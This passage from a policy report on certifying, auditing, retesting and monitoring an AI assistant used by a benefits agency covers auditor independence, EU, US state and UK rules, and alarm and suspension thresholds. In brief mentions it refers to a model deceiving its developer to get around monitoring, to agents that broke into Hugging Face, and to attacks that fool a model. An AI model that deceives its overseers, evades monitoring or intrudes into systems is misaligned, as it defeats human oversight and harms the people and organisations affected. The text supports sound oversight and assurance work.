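| Assessor | Checks the evidence | A certification company | Any firm the agency hires |
| Accreditation body | Checks that the assessor is competent and impartial | A national body, such as UKAS in Britain | None |
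| Regulator | Punishes false claims or stops sales | Usually none, because the standard is voluntary | The Federal Trade Commission, if the vendor deceives buyers |

The third column is more complete than the last because ISO and IEC have also written a standard for the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements including what auditors must know about AI and how long an audit should take. UKAS, the British accreditation body, has been developing a scheme to accredit companies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

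Accreditation makes an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate more trustworthy, but the certificate still covers only how the vendor manages its AI. These certificates normally last three years, with a shorter audit each year. A vendor that updates its model every 90 days would release about 12 versions in those three years.

### What an assessor needs

An assessor needs independence, access, expertise and something to lose if the work is bad. Independence is difficult when the vendor pays. As an invented example, suppose an assessor earns $200,000 a year from the assistant's vendor and expects to keep the contract for five years. Failing the assistant could cost the assessor $1 million. If passing an unsafe assistant carries a 5 percent chance of being found out and losing $5 million, the expected cost is only $250,000, so an assessor that cared only about money would pass the assistant.

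*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US board that inspects financial auditors. Congress created that board after Enron collapsed, because Enron's auditor had earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from its proposals, but this doesn't affect the validity of its argument about payment.

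The agency can avoid the problem for its own certificate by choosing and paying the assessor itself. For a model with thousands of buyers, the vendors could pay into a common fund and let an accreditation body assign the assessors.

Access determines what an assessor can find out. With an ordinary customer account, an assessor could run 300,000 cases through the assistant but could not tell whether the vendor had trained the model on similar test letters. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the first, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the third or fourth level.

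Experts are scarce too. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), by the trade association techUK, describes a shortage of people who combine technical, legal and ethical skills with knowledge of a particular sector. The few people who are good at attacking frontier models can usually earn more at the companies that make them.

Liability gives the assessor a reason to be careful. In the French breast implant scandal of 2010, a manufacturer had filled implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the manufacturer's quality system without testing the implants, and French courts later held the certifier liable. The EU's AI Act requires official assessors to carry liability insurance. An agency could require the same in its contract, which would also give an insurer a stake in the quality of the assessor's work.

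### What happened when Boeing checked for the regulator

Regulators short of experts often let the manufacturer's own staff do some of the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this with the Boeing 737 MAX:

1. About 1,500 Boeing employees were authorised to check designs on the FAA's behalf, while an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.
2. During development, Boeing made the flight-control software much more powerful. It could now move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, and it also worked at low speed.
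3. Important FAA engineers did not know about the change and never fully assessed the new version.
4. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the employees doing this work who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.
5. Two crashes killed 346 people. In 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who does the checking and made it illegal for managers to interfere.

The assistant's vendor will also have to do most of the testing, because it knows the system best. But the Boeing case shows why the vendor should not decide whether a change is important enough to report to the assessor.

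### Self-assessment and notified bodies in Europe

In the European Union, the vendor of the benefits assistant could lawfully assess it itself, with no outside assessor. The AI Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems do this assessment themselves, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. National authorities can inspect the system later.

The Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need one, such as many medical devices. A national authority approves and monitors each notified body. The Digital Omnibus, in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains that if a product's own safety law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead of an outside assessment, adding high-risk AI does not remove that choice.

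Notified bodies are usually private companies that work under contract to the manufacturer. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) notes that scholars have criticised this arrangement. Self-assessment is hardly more independent, so the criticism supports changing who pays notified bodies more than it supports abolishing them.

There may also be too few notified bodies approved for AI in time. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that authorities might not be able to start approving bodies for AI until early 2027. That would leave less than two years for authorities to approve the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices before the rules apply in August 2028.

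The Digital Omnibus lets notified bodies that already work under product safety laws apply through a single procedure. Under certain conditions, it also lets them assess high-risk AI without separate approval for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products apply, so a manufacturer that leaves its assessment until the spring of 2028 will need a body with full approval.

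### State laws in America

No federal law requires an outside audit of an AI developer, and the audits in the September 2026 accord are voluntary. Three states have passed laws about the largest developers. The dates and deadlines for California and New York come partly from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
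| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the audit requirement the most significant difference between Illinois's law and those of the other two states. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the requirement to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but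 the payment cannot depend on the result.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's right to see the report is also subject to redactions.

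These rules on independence and access are better than the accord's. But the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, which mostly means writing a framework and following it. The Act sets no level of acceptable risk, so a developer can pass the audit with a framework that allows high risk.

The definition of a critical incident is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a developer's most dangerous model and the developer would have no duty under this Act to report it until someone was hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the agents that broke into Hugging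 Face met this definition.

A buyer would learn little from the incident reports, because Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2029. The benefits agency should therefore require the vendor by contract to report incidents to it directly. People harmed by a violation cannot sue under the Illinois Act, and New York's law also bars such suits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

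### Britain's plan for a market in assurance

Britain wants private firms to do more of the checking. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, although firms that assess other companies' systems are a relatively small part of it. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) describes three ways to improve quality:

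1. A professional body could certify or register individual assessors. The government thought it might be too early for a regulated profession because the skills are still changing.
2. A certifier could approve a particular method, such as a way of testing a model's performance. This would make assessments more consistent, but the cost could keep out small firms and the method could soon be out of date.
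3. UKAS could accredit whole firms. It would need technical standards to judge them against, and there are few so far.

The government started with the people who assess AI. A consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for computing, began work in June 2026. In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, list the skills assessors need and work out what information assessors need from clients. techUK expects AI auditors to be the first group to get professional certification.

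The plan also includes better measurement. The National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, asked in September for evidence on which testing problems to tackle first. Crick (2026), in *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*, points out that a buyer needs to know how uncertain a test result is and how far it applies to the buyer's setting. The benefits agency would still have to answer both questions even if every assessor in Britain were certified.

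The UK AI Security Institute, the government's own testing body, has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported that the US reversed the request in October.

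Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the interruption lasted 17 days. They suggest that the institute help set requirements for British firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and that UKAS then approve the firms that meet them. This would give buyers a list of competent assessors, but it would not give those assessors access to American models, and Washington could interrupt that access again.

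### CAISSI's independence

On 8 November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the US government's testing centre, CAISSI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. According to the report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the centre's parent body, now also runs the centre.

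Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but in a statement it pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and the planned report on AI risks, and promised continued US leadership.

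The halt in publication began earlier. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the June order. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) urged the centre to resume publishing and stressed its work on weaknesses in Chinese models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a web page about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.

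None of this shows that anyone has changed a test result, and the account of the new reporting line rests on two anonymous sources. But the White House also wants American AI companies to succeed, so it has a motive to keep bad results about their models quiet. If the centre resumed publishing only about Chinese models, buyers would have good reason to suspect the White House of doing this. In the meantime, the benefits agency cannot base a certificate on results it has not seen.

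### A re-approval rule for the assistant

Even an excellent certificate describes the assistant on one date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. The agency could write this into the assistant's certificate:

| Change | Evidence it undoes | What the agency repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New model weights | The error rate and the attack results | Full retest: 300,000 fresh cases and six weeks of attacks |
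| New instructions to the model | The same, because new wording can affect any answer | Full retest |
| New tool | The same, plus the limits on what a fooled model can do | Full retest, plus a check of the tool's restrictions |
| New users, such as people who write in Polish | None for existing users, but there is no evidence for the new ones | Partial retest: enough cases from the new group |
| Newly found attack | The attack results | Partial retest: the new attack and variations of it |
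| Repair to the address filter | The proof about the email tool | Partial retest: the proof and the hostile test program |
| New layout for the clerks' screens | None | No retest, but the agency records the change |

The size of a partial retest depends on the error rate the agency accepts for the affected group. If 1,000 people a day write in Polish, the agency might accept one misdirected record per 10,000 of their cases, or one every ten days. It would then need 30,000 Polish test cases with no misdirected records, instead of 300,000.

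A new attack is the easiest change to overlook because the assistant itself stays the same. The agency could give itself two days to try each newly published attack, and switch off email if the attack works. If the vendor then retrains the model to fix the weakness, the new weights require a full retest.

With an update every 90 days, the attack exercises in full retests would alone take about 24 weeks a year. The agency can keep using the old version during a retest, but only if its contract requires the vendor to keep that version available. It also needs a faster process for urgent repairs. For example, once a repaired version completes 30,000 test cases without a failure, the agency could use it for up to two months, as long as clerks approve every email until the full retest is complete.

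Small changes can add up. If each of ten minor changes raised the error rate by 20 percent, a partial retest after any one of them would probably not detect the increase, but the final rate would be about six times the original. The agency should therefore run a full retest at least once a year, even if no single change required one.

The vendor should have to report every change, and the assessor should decide which row of the table it belongs in. Otherwise, a vendor might describe new weights as a "performance improvement" and skip the retest.

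### Changes approved in advance

Makers of AI medical devices in the United States can get some changes approved in advance. Congress allowed this in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its final guidance for AI in December 2024. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the planned changes, explains how the maker will carry out and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Any other significant change still needs one.

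Suppose a program looks for bleeding in brain scans. The plan might let the maker retrain it on images from a new scanner, provided it still finds at least 95 percent of bleeds in a fresh set of scans. If the retrained program finds only 93 percent, the maker cannot release it under the plan. The maker also could not use the plan to turn the program into a tumour detector.

The benefits agency could approve a similar plan for new versions of a form. The vendor would adjust the assistant to read the new form, run the full retest with fresh letters, and release the updated assistant if it met the original limits. The agency would not have to make a new decision each time.

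The plan works less well when the vendor buys its model from another company. The maker of the brain-scan program controls how the program is trained and knows what it intends to change. The developer of a general-purpose model may change thousands of abilities at once to suit other customers, and the assistant's vendor cannot describe those changes in advance. A replacement model should therefore get a new approval.

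The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### Monitoring, suspension and recall

Federal agencies' existing security monitoring would not detect a rise in misdirected records, so certification requires a separate alarm. At the certified limit, the assistant would misdirect about seven records a week. The agency could decide in advance to suspend email whenever its monitoring program finds 15 or more in a week. An assistant exactly at the limit would set off this alarm by chance about once every three and a half years. If the error rate rose to three times the limit, the chance of an alarm in the first week would be 93 percent, assuming that the program catches every error and the errors are independent.

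Setting the number beforehand is important because suspending the assistant means clerks must take over its work. If one clerk can handle 40 cases a day, replacing the assistant completely would take 2,500 clerks. Managers who don't have that many to spare will look for reasons to keep it running. They will find it easier to suspend one function at a time, for example by letting the assistant continue to draft letters while clerks send them.

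The agency also needs a plan in case it loses the model without warning, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. It could keep a second model that has passed the same tests, or decide which claims its clerks would handle first. Returning to the previous version works only if the vendor still runs it and it does not have the same fault.

A vendor can replace a faulty AI model in minutes, but the agency still has to find the people the model harmed. Suppose the assistant misread one pension form for 20 days before anyone noticed. It would have handled two million cases in that time. If its logs record the model version and the type of form, the agency might need to check only 40,000 cases, which would take 100 clerks ten days. Without those records, the clerks would need 500 days to check every case, and some households would wait more than a year for money they were already owed.
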